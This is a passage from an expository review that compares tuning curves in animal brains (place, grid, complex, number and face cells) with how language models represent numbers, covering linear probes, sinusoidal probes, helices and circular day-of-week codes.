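The first wave falls all the way from one end of the track to the other, so it is a monotonic code, and the later waves have more and more peaks. Mixing the first nine waves with a constant can produce ten bumps, each centred on a different part of the track, with small ripples on either side. The mixing is reversible, so the waves and the bumps carry the same information about position. As with the circle, a sparse coding step favours the bumps because only a few need to be active at once.

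In the model by Franzius and colleagues, which variable the cells represent depends on how the animal moves as well as on the objective. If the animal turns its head quickly but walks slowly, its position changes slowly, so the slow signals mainly reflect position. If it turns slowly and moves fast, they mainly reflect direction. Sparse coding makes the tuning local in both cases.

PCA can do the reverse and produce grid cells from place cells. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016) used a one-layer network whose learning rule closely resembles PCA. The network's inputs behave like place cells, so each output's weights form a map of the floor. These maps become hexagonal grids when the network cannot use negative values.

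A simplified calculation shows why that restriction matters. As with the ring of head direction cells, the principal components of evenly spaced bumps are waves. On a large floor, waves with the same wavelength but different directions have equal variance, so stripes, a square pattern made from two waves, and a hexagonal pattern made from three are equally good solutions for PCA. Suppose waves of one wavelength carry all the variance and every negative weight is set to zero. After rescaling the weights to length 1, stripes and squares keep half of their variance, because their peaks and troughs are mirror images. The hexagonal pattern keeps about 64%, because its peaks are twice as high as its troughs are deep, so it explains the most variance of the three when negative weights are ruled out.

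Sparse coding can produce place-like fields from grid cell signals. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Properties of Hippocampal Place Cells* (2022), model cells received signals from simulated grid cells as a virtual rat explored a box one metre square. After non-negative sparse coding, 94 of the 100 model cells met the study's criteria for place cells, and their fields covered the box. So a researcher who finds place-like features with a sparse dictionary, as others have in language models, needs to check whether the dictionary produced the features' shape.

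Training tasks can have similar effects. According to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), recurrent networks develop grid-like units when trained to track position from movement, and place-like units when trained to reconstruct what an animal senses. These networks differ in their inputs as well as their objectives, so they test the effect of the objective less directly than the PCA and sparse coding models do.

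Units resembling place and grid cells may not require a spatial task. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, used a general model of how people learn concepts, which groups similar experiences into clusters. When they gave it locations instead of concepts, it developed units of this kind. They attribute this to the fairly even spread of locations an animal visits. On conceptual tasks, where examples are sparser and differ in more ways, the same model developed other kinds of representation.

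Luo and colleagues, in the journal *eLife*, reported units resembling spatial cell types even in networks that had not been trained. In a network with random weights that processes camera images, nearby positions produce similar images and therefore similar activity. Each unit's activity therefore varies fairly smoothly with position, and some units will happen to have one main peak. Shuffling tests don't remove these units, because their activity does depend on position. To show that training produced place cells, a researcher has to find more of them, or sharper ones, than in an untrained network of the same design, using the same tests.

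## Tuning curves in sensory and decision areas of the brain

Place cells track where an animal is, but neurons in much of the cortex respond to what the animal sees or is about to do. Researchers looking for ramps missed symmetric codes in some of these areas, and found ramps in others where they had expected bumps.

### Complex cells in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex contains two classic types of neuron. A simple cell responds to a light or dark bar at an exact position. A complex cell responds to a bar anywhere in a small region, and responds equally well if light and dark are swapped.

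The standard models of simple and complex cells both use filters. A filter assigns a weight to each position and moment in the stimulus, and its output, *s*, is the weighted sum. A simple cell's modeled firing rate is *s*² when *s* is positive and zero otherwise. A complex cell's modeled rate is *s*₁² + *s*₂², where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the outputs of two filters. The second filter resembles the first, but its light and dark stripes are shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

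To estimate a cell's filter, researchers show random patterns and average the ones that come just before each spike. This spike-triggered average, a correlation method, recovers the filter of a standard simple cell. For a complex cell, the average is flat because any pattern and its negative produce the same number of spikes and cancel, just as the two sides of a symmetric tuning curve do.

Spike-triggered covariance measures the spread of the patterns that preceded spikes instead of their average. Suppose *s* follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the firing rate is proportional to *s*². Among these patterns, the variance of *s* is then E[*s*⁴]/E[*s*²] = 3. If *k* filters contribute equally, the variance along each is 1 + 2/*k*. It stays at 1 along every direction that doesn't affect the cell's firing, so running PCA on these patterns picks out the filters. A direction with unusually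 low variance is suppressive, meaning the cell fires less when the pattern contains a lot of it. Unlike in ordinary PCA on activations, the cell's response determines which patterns are analyzed.

Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied both methods to 18 simple and 41 complex cells in macaque monkeys. A screen showed a row of 8 to 32 bars, each randomly black or white, and the pattern changed every 10 milliseconds for 15 to 80 minutes. The researchers analysed the 160 milliseconds before each spike.

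One typical complex cell had a weak spike-triggered average, but the covariance method found seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters in it. The standard model predicts two excitatory filters. The one-filter model had seemed adequate for simple cells because their averages gave a sensible filter, but every simple cell had between one and three additional excitatory filters. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters, and in those cells the strongest suppression reduced the response to a strong stimulus by 63% on average.

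To check that the extra filters were real, Rust and colleagues turned them into movies and played these while recording from some of the complex cells. The standard model predicted only a weak response to the sixth filter of one cell, but the cell responded strongly.

The number of filters found depends partly on how long the experiment lasts. By the formula 1 + 2/*k*, each filter stands out less when more of them contribute to the response, and with few spikes the variances fluctuate by chance. At 50 spikes per stimulus dimension, the minimum that Rust and colleagues accepted, chance alone would spread the variances from roughly 0.74 to 1.30. An earlier study of cats had found only two excitatory filters in most complex cells and no suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues think this was probably because it recorded fewer spikes. Their own counts are also minimums, since more spikes could reveal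 more filters.

Other mixtures of the filters describe the cell's responses equally well, so the filters are not necessarily the cell's working parts. When Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell with ten subunits, the covariance method returned filters that resembled those of real cells but looked different from the simulated subunits. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* instead clusters the patterns that precede spikes. It found four subunits for one simple cell and eight for one complex cell, and the subunits within each cell were roughly shifted copies of one another. Asking for one more subunit typically split an existing one in two, much as features split in larger sparse dictionaries.

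### Neurons that respond to number

In the early 2000s, Andreas Nieder, Earl Miller and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots, from one to five. They found neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex that responded most to a particular number. But in the first prefrontal recordings, 131 neurons were selective for number while the dots were in view, and 81 of these responded most to either one or five. Over such a short range, a tuning curve that peaks at one looks much like a response that steadily decreases as the number of dots increases.

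Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, extended the range of numbers tested to 30. They recorded 519 prefrontal neurons and found that 150 were selective for number while the dots were in view. For every number tested, at least one neuron fired most at that number. A neuron that fires most at 20 and less on both sides cannot have a ramp-shaped tuning curve, so these recordings establish that bump-tuned number neurons exist.

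The neurons that preferred 1 or 30 are harder to classify. Nieder and Merten argue that if these were ramps, their tuning curves should be broader than the rest. They measured width as the distance between the two points at half height, divided by the lower of the two. The width was 0.80 for neurons that preferred 1 and 1.04 for those that preferred 30, compared with an average of about 1.2. However, the experiment measured only one side of the curve for these neurons, and the other side came from fitting a bell curve, which assumes the shape.

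Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found mostly ramp-shaped tuning curves. They recorded 57 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal area involved in eye movements. A monkey saw 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots and then looked at a target on the other side of the screen. The number of dots predicted how much juice the monkey would get, but the monkey did not have to judge the number.

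An analysis of variance, which can detect tuning curves of any shape, selected 35 of the 57 neurons. Of these, 30 responded most to the smallest or largest number, compared with the 14 expected if preferences had been spread evenly over the five numbers. Linear regression then classified 14 neurons as having responses that rose with number and 17 as having responses that fell.

The regression is weaker evidence for ramps than the preferences are. Five neurons responded most to 4, 8 or 16, and all five also passed the regression test. A noiseless unit that responded only to 16 dots would have a correlation of 0.35 with the logarithm of the number, so with enough trials it would count as rising. Both research groups used analysis of variance to find number neurons, but they summarised the neurons differently. Reporting a preferred number makes a ramp look like a bump at the edge of the range.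 An off-centre bump also has a slope, so it looks like a ramp when the slope is what gets reported.

The experiments also differed in where the dots appeared, which could have changed the neurons' responses. Nieder and Miller found that only 10 of 77 LIP neurons were selective for number, and those were bump-tuned. They showed the dots near the centre of gaze, but each LIP neuron responds mostly to one region off to the side. Roitman and colleagues located that region for each neuron and put the dots there, which may explain why they found so many more selective neurons.

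The measured tuning also depends on the time window. In the data from Roitman and colleagues, all the number-sensitive neurons at first responded more to larger numbers. About 40 to 60 milliseconds later, one of the two groups began to respond more to smaller numbers.

Nieder and Merten mention a proposal that the task determines the code. Deciding which of two quantities is larger would favour ramps, while deciding whether they are the same would favour bumps. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, provide a partial test. They trained pigeons on a matching task and recorded from an area that processes visual input before it reaches the bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. They reported only ramps, so a matching task does not guarantee bumps in every area. But they sorted all selective neurons into two groups, rising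 and falling, by overall trend, and showed only one to five dots. Some of the ramps could therefore be bumps that peak near the end of the range.

| | Nieder and Merten | Roitman and colleagues | Wu, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and area | Monkey, prefrontal cortex | Monkey, area LIP | Pigeon, entopallium |
| Numbers shown | 1 to 30 | 2 to 32 | 1 to 5 |
| Judgement required | Same number or not | None about number | Same number or not |
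| Selective neurons | 150 of 519 | 35 of 57 | 191 of 467 |
| Reported shape | Bumps across the whole range | 30 of 35 highest at one end | 155 rising, 36 falling |

Both codes may be real and belong to different stages of one process. In several computer models, units that add up the items feed into units that each respond to one number. Roitman and colleagues suggest that LIP could supply the summed signal. Nieder and Merten object that the prefrontal neurons preferring 1 or 30 were too sharply tuned to be such inputs, and that neurons preferring 30 were hardly more common than those preferring numbers in the middle of the range. Their objection doesn't rule out inputs from another area, but nobody in these studies recorded the two kinds of neuron together and showed that one drives the other.

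Human perception gives some support to bump-shaped tuning. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* reports that after people looked at 50 dots for a while, smaller numbers seemed even smaller and larger numbers even larger. Tiring bump-tuned units near 50 would push estimates away from 50 on both sides, whereas tiring a pair of opposed ramps would shift every estimate the same way.

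Evidence from silencing neurons is less specific. According to *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus in the discrimination of visual number*, silencing the parietal region that contains many number neurons made monkeys worse at comparing numbers, but also at a colour task. The region contributes to comparing numbers, but the experiment doesn't show that the number neurons are responsible.

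### Face cells and the axes of face space

In the human medial temporal lobe, some neurons respond to very different pictures of the same person, such as Jennifer Aniston. *Simple and complex cells revisited* contrasts this kind of code, in which a neuron's response peaks at one individual in the space of possible faces, with one in which the response rises steadily along an axis of that space.

Le Chang and Doris Tsao tested the two ideas in 2017 on 205 face cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, using 2,000 computer-generated faces. They described each face with 50 numbers. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal cortex* explains that 25 of these are principal components of the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The other 25 are principal components of the images after morphing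 has moved every face's landmarks to their average positions.

Chang and Tsao found that a cell's response was close to a straight-line function of these numbers. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀,

where **f** lists the 50 features, **c** is the cell's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant. Moving a face along the axis steadily raises the response. Changing it in any direction at right angles to the axis has no effect, so Chang and Tsao could construct faces that looked completely different but produced the same response in a given cell.

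The faces that a cell with a ramp responds to most strongly need not look alike, though someone who looked only at those faces might think the cell was tuned to individuals. If the 50 features vary independently and by equal amounts, two faces from the top 1% of a cell's responses are, on average, about 99% as far apart as two random faces, because they resemble each other along only one of the 50 dimensions.

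The spike-triggered average cannot by itself distinguish a ramp from a bump. It gives the preferred axis of a cell with ramp tuning, but it also gives an axis for a cell with a bump centred on one unusual face, pointing from the average face towards that face. The flat tuning at right angles to the axis is much better evidence for a ramp, because a bump falls off in every direction. Even so, a very broad bump centred on an extreme caricature would look like a ramp over the range of ordinary faces.

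Researchers disagree about how widely bump-shaped tuning had been accepted. In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) call the idea of one neuron for each face a straw man and point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons represent faces. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Chang and Tsao overturned a consensus, but it doesn't undermine their measurements. It also doesn't rule out bump-shaped tuning, since the neurons in a population could have overlapping bumps centred on different faces.

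Later work limits what we can infer about a cell from its axis. The 50 features describe whole faces, so a cell that responded only to eye width would have an axis that mixed all the features affecting eye width. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies in photographs of macaques, and found that neurons mostly responded to individual parts and hardly at all to particular combinations.

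The axis also depends on the images and the time window used to measure it. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) measured the axes of face cells with faces and with other objects, and found no correlation between the two. When the monkey saw a face, the cells first responded along their object axis, then switched to their face axis about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. A spike-triggered average over the whole response would blend the two axes into one that doesn't match the cell's tuning at any moment.

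### Decision signals in areas LIP and MT

In a common test of decision-making, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are going, and reports the answer with an eye movement. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion itself. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) change their firing gradually as the evidence builds up, which suggested that the decision forms there.

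Leor Katz and colleagues tested this in 2016 by recording from both areas and then temporarily silencing each with a drug. Activity in LIP was strongly correlated with the monkeys' choices, even when the motion was the same, while activity in MT was only weakly correlated with them. But silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at judging motion, while silencing LIP hardly changed their performance. LIP still had some influence, since silencing it changed which target the monkeys picked when they could choose freely.

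Correlation could rank the areas in the wrong order. Suppose the choice depends on the average activity of 100 independent, equally noisy MT neurons. Across trials with the same stimulus, each neuron's correlation with that average is 1/√100, or 0.1. A neuron elsewhere that received a copy of the finished decision would have a correlation near 1, although silencing it would not affect the choice. Real MT neurons share some of their noise, which raises their correlations, but a search for the neurons that best predict the choice still favours neurons that receive the decision after it is made.

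The main objection is that other areas may have taken over when LIP was silent. Katz and colleagues had argued against several forms of compensation, because the lack of an effect was stable across trials and sessions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* reports compensation in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of motion, and two judged which of two targets had flashed first. The researchers mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in one hemisphere, then silenced LIP there. The monkeys' choices became biased, but the bias faded within a session, and more gradually across sessions, even though the neurons were still silent.

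Losing LIP on one side may be easier to compensate for than losing MT. If a monkey starts choosing one side too often, it can learn from the missed rewards and shift its criterion to correct the bias. After the loss of MT, shifting the criterion can't restore motion information that never reached the rest of the brain. The fading bias therefore suggests that LIP normally contributes to the decision, but also shows that the monkeys can perform well without LIP on that side.

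The size of the effect also depends on the action. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* found that silencing LIP affected choices monkeys made with their eyes much more than choices they made by reaching. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements, seems to have a more specific role in the decision. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), silencing it on one side raised the amount of evidence monkeys needed for choices towards the affected side by about 32%.

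A newer approach combines the two scores. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) measured how well electrical activity in MT and another visual area, V4, predicted a monkey's choice, then silenced the local neurons and repeated the measurement. The comparison helps separate signals that contribute to a decision from signals that arrive from elsewhere.

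### How many dimensions PCA finds

These studies mostly examine one neuron at a time. When researchers record from hundreds of neurons, they often run PCA first and count how many components they need to explain most of the variance. They may then use this count to estimate how many variables the population represents. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that this estimate can be far too high for bump-tuned neurons, even with unlimited data and no noise.

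Consider neurons whose preferred values are evenly spaced around a circle, such as the possible directions of motion. Each has a bell-shaped tuning curve with standard deviation σ, measured as a fraction of the circle. The principal components are waves, as they are for head direction cells, and the variance of the waves with *p* cycles is proportional to

exp(−4π²σ²*p*²).

Narrow bumps need many waves, for the same reason that a short click contains more frequencies than a steady hum. Explaining 95% of the total variance takes about 0.44/σ components. That is about 9 when σ is 5% of the circle and 44 when it is 1%, although the neurons represent only one variable.

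With σ at 5%, a two-dimensional plot of the first two waves in the same data forms a neat ring, which correctly suggests a single circular variable. The component count suggests about nine variables, because the first two waves explain only about 39% of the variance once the researcher has subtracted each neuron's average.

The number of components needed grows quickly with the number of variables. If each neuron has a bump in two variables, the components are combinations of waves in both. With σ still at 5%, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 9 components for one variable, about 95 for two and about 1,000 for three. In an example from De and Chaudhuri, neurons with broad bumps in eight variables needed more than 600,000 components.

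Ramps can cause the same exponential growth if a neuron multiplies them together. De and Chaudhuri also simulated neurons whose response was the product of several S-shaped curves, one for each variable. For example, a neuron might respond more strongly to a stimulus the more the animal attends to it. If neurons add the ramps instead, as in the rule for face cells, the population needs no more components than there are features.

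The problem can be hard to see in small experiments. PCA cannot find more components than there are recorded neurons, and a simple task covers only a few combinations of the variables. The count may therefore look reasonable at first but keep rising as researchers record more neurons or make the task richer. De and Chaudhuri suggest that PCA has often worked well either because tasks were simple or because activity in some areas, such as the motor cortex, does lie close to a flat, low-dimensional space. Where tuning is narrow, they recommend methods that estimate the dimension of the curved surface itself.

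## Numbers in language models: a line, a helix or a set of waves

Some neurons in monkeys respond most to one particular number of dots, and others respond more the more dots there are. Language models also represent numbers, and between 2024 and 2026 researchers described these representations as a straight line, a set of circles, a helix and a collection of waves. Most studied similar models, from families such as Llama and Mistral, but they searched for different shapes.

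A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The model's layers then update these lists. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have one token per digit, so they have to combine three tokens to get the value of 537.

### Linear probes

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to two sizes of Llama 2 and to Mistral 7B. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the models' activations. Predicted and true logarithms were highly correlated at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

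A high correlation is easy to get over such a wide range. Each length from 2 to 10 digits was equally common, so length alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. A probe that only counted digits would have a correlation of about 0.995. A probe with a typical error of 10% would have a correlation above 0.999, but only about 8% of its predictions would fall within 1% of the right number. In the first layer, the probe's predictions mostly followed the number of digits.

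Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which can fit curved relations, and found that they did no better than linear ones. They concluded that the code is linear or nearly so, and suggested that it might simply be imprecise. But both kinds of probe were trained to predict the number's logarithm, which differs by less than 0.003 between 537 and 538, so getting the last digit right would barely have reduced their error.

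The probe's direction affected the output. When the researchers added it to the activations in six of Mistral's layers, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. But any increase counted as a success, so the test provides little information about precision.

Another of their experiments suggests a digit-based code. For the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 7 in 5678 with the activation at the same place in 9999. A probe at the 7 can read the value of all the digits so far, 567. If the model had used that value, the replacement should have turned 5678 into 9998. Instead, the model answered as if the number were 5698.

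Numbers that a model recalls, such as the year a person was born, fit the linear description better. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for them with partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions that vary with the model's answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions explained 91% of the variance in birth years. Earlier work on similar properties had used PCA, which ignores the answers, and needed 50 to 100 components.

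Moving the activations along a birth-year direction changed Llama's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and later years. The researchers scored these edits by Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer, which averaged 0.84 for birth years. This score ignores how much the answer changes. Moving the activations for the town of Zittau along a population direction raised its stated population from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

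The directions were also not very specific. Edits along the birth-year direction also changed the stated year of death, with an average correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected because people born later tend to die later, but the model may also have a general direction for numerical size.

### Probes shaped like waves

A single direction is a poor way to store exact integers. With 1,000 integers, a linear probe would have to explain more than 99.9999% of the variance for its output to round to the right one 95% of the time.

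A wave that repeats every ten numbers makes neighbouring numbers much easier to tell apart than one that repeats every 1,000. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on a circle with ten positions and 0.36 degrees apart on a circle with 1,000. If the circles have the same radius, the gap on the ten-position circle is about 98 times as long. The ten-position circle puts 7 and 17 at the same point, so telling them apart requires a wave with a different period.

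The activation of a unit that follows such a wave peaks at several numbers. Over the range 0 to 999, its absolute correlation with the number is below 0.01 wherever the peaks fall, so ranking units by correlation would put it near the bottom.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. For an embedding **x**, the probes were:

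- Linear: *f*(**x**) = **a** · **x** + *b*
- Log-linear: *f*(**x**) = exp(**a** · **x** + *b*) − 1
- Sinusoidal: *f*(**x**) = (*W*ₒᵤₜ *S*)ᵀ (*W*ᵢₙ **x**)
- Binary: *f*(**x**) = (*W*ₒᵤₜ *B*)ᵀ (*W*ᵢₙ **x**)

The linear and log-linear probes output one number, which the researchers rounded. The other two probes output a score for each of the 1,000 integers, and the integer with the highest score is the prediction. In both, *W*ᵢₙ compresses the embedding to 100 numbers. One probe uses *S*, a fixed table of sine and cosine waves evaluated at each integer, and the other uses *B*, a table of the integers written in binary. *W*ₒᵤₜ maps each integer's wave values or binary digits to 100 numbers, and the integer's score measures how well the compressed embedding matches them.

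Because the tables are fixed, the probe has a template even for integers missing from its training data. A fair test has to use such integers, because a model has only one embedding for each integer. The researchers split the integers into 20 groups and tested each probe on one group at a time after training it on the rest.

The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect on almost every model, and it consistently beat the other three. Its accuracy fell to zero when, as a control, the researchers shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random numbers. The binary probe is the fairest comparison, because it has the same design except for its table. The linear probe had only one direction to work with instead of 100. All the probes start from weighted sums of the embedding, so the waves are linearly readable too, but reading the whole value takes more than one weighted sum.

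OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may store exact numbers in some other form, or build the waves in later layers.

To test whether Llama 3 1B uses the pattern, Kadlčík and colleagues repaired the embeddings that did not fit it. The probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999, so they kept it fixed and adjusted those four embeddings until it read them correctly. The model's error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This suggests that the model uses the waves, but the evidence comes from only four numbers in one small model. Misread numbers were involved in 41% of OLMo 2 13B's addition errors but in none of Llama 3 8B's subtraction errors.

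A follow-up by much the same team, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, examined activations for numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical writing. Its new probe gives each component a single wave and learns the amplitude *a*ⱼ, phase φⱼ and frequency *f*ⱼ. With *z*ⱼ for the compressed activation, the score for the integer *n* is

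Σ *a*ⱼ sin(φⱼ + *f*ⱼ*n*) *z*ⱼ.

In most of the layers and models tested, the sinusoidal probes decoded more than 90% of numbers correctly. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic did not work on ordinary text.

The choice of probe also affects what researchers conclude about long numbers, which Llama splits into groups of three digits. A sinusoidal probe applied to the activation at the last group identified the group before it with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into predicted words, recovered earlier groups at most about half the time, and none more than two groups back. A researcher using only TunedLens would have thought that the model had lost most of this information.

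Štefánik and colleagues call the representation almost perfectly universal, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the models they compared, but they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. They also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, because of hardware limits.

### Circles and a helix

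Other researchers found periodic codes using different methods. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started by examining the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the answer wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented numbers as noisy positions on a line, its wrong answers would instead be slightly too large or too small.

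They trained a circular probe for each digit. The probe maps an activation to two numbers, and its target for a digit *t* is the point

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)),

so the angle gives the digit. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases the accuracy was usually below 20%. When Levy and Geva tried to read the whole value from one circle with 2,000 positions, they succeeded less than 1% of the time.

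They took this to mean that the models store digits instead of values. But the later sinusoidal probes could read exact values by combining many waves. A single large circle would be expected to fail when neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, so its failure doesn't show that the value is missing.

Levy and Geva also flipped activations to the opposite side of a digit's circle, which should shift the digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325. Llama's output was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases and close in about half. With a similar edit based on a linear probe, the output was exactly right in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model seems to have other information about the number.

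Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles in one formula. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted mixture of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*),

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the formula traces a helix, like a spiral staircase that goes round once every *T* steps while the first term carries it upwards.

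They chose most of the periods with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period. In GPT-J, an older open model, the transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. These peaks alone don't establish that the model represents numbers as circles, because ten separate units, each responding to one final digit, would also produce peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2, along with 10/3 and 5/2.

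The linear term came from PCA. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component was nearly linear in the number, but for 0 to 360 it jumped at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. A line is also hard to distinguish from a slow wave, because half a cycle of a cosine has an absolute correlation of about 0.99 with the number. A linear probe would find either one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong value of *a*, inserted the helix's approximation of the activation for the right value, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, or a polynomial in *a*. The table gives the largest rise each approximation produced at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real activation.

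| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovered more of the real activation's effect than PCA did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. But PCA did better on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, which means the activations contain useful structure that the helix leaves out. On division by 5, where the exact last digit matters less, a polynomial did as well as the helix. A study that tested only addition could easily have concluded that the helix was the model's entire representation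 of numbers.

A network could use the circles to add numbers. If *a* and *b* are angles, then cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, so the network can add them by multiplying their coordinates and combining the products. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that the models do something like this. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, slow waves mainly give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves give remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

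The same machinery may serve other tasks. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that also works on days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. When the researchers moved the module's output around its circles, the model named a different month. However, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so the model may also use other signals.

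### Days of the week

Some of the first circles that researchers found in large language models represent days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with a large dictionary tends to divide a circle among many entries, so a researcher who reads them one at a time would probably see unrelated features. Engels and colleagues grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order.

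A plot of seven points cannot show whether the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for early and late times shift a day's position towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

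Moving activations round the circle of days at a steady speed in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. Stating a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from stating a time.

The model does represent the time of day, but in directions outside the plane of the circle. In prompts that combined a day with an hour, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay in these directions. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in one of these directions changed the prediction by one to two hours. In web text, too, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in between.

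The circle may not be the full shape, even for the points themselves. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that the points for the months also rise and fall along a third principal component. PCA would find extra waves of this kind in a ring of units with bump-shaped tuning.

A probe built for waves can also introduce errors. When Štefánik and colleagues tested their new probe on the days of the week, it identified every day except Monday in every model. When they reversed the list, it missed Sunday instead. The probe missed whichever day came first, so the error came from its formula, not from the models.

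### Strong waves that a linear probe cannot read

The studies that used linear probes missed waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, where a Fourier transform shows strong waves that a linear probe can't use.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including Transformers, other kinds of language model, and word embeddings that predate large language models. They call the appearance of these peaks spectral convergence. The peaks appeared even when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

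Geometric convergence is their name for a stricter property, that a linear probe can read the remainder after dividing the number by the period. For period 10, this is the last digit. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With *T* possible remainders, all equally common,

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*).

Several networks were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. At period 10, the Transformer scored 85, meaning the probe got about 87% of last digits right. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger peak than the Transformer but scored no better than chance.

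Their Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Let *e*(*n*) be the embedding of *n*, for *N* numbers in total, and group the numbers by remainder, so that 7, 17, 27 and so on form one group. Write μᵣ for the average embedding of group *r* and μ for the overall average. The between-class scatter measures how far apart the group averages are:

*S*_B = (1/*T*) Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ.
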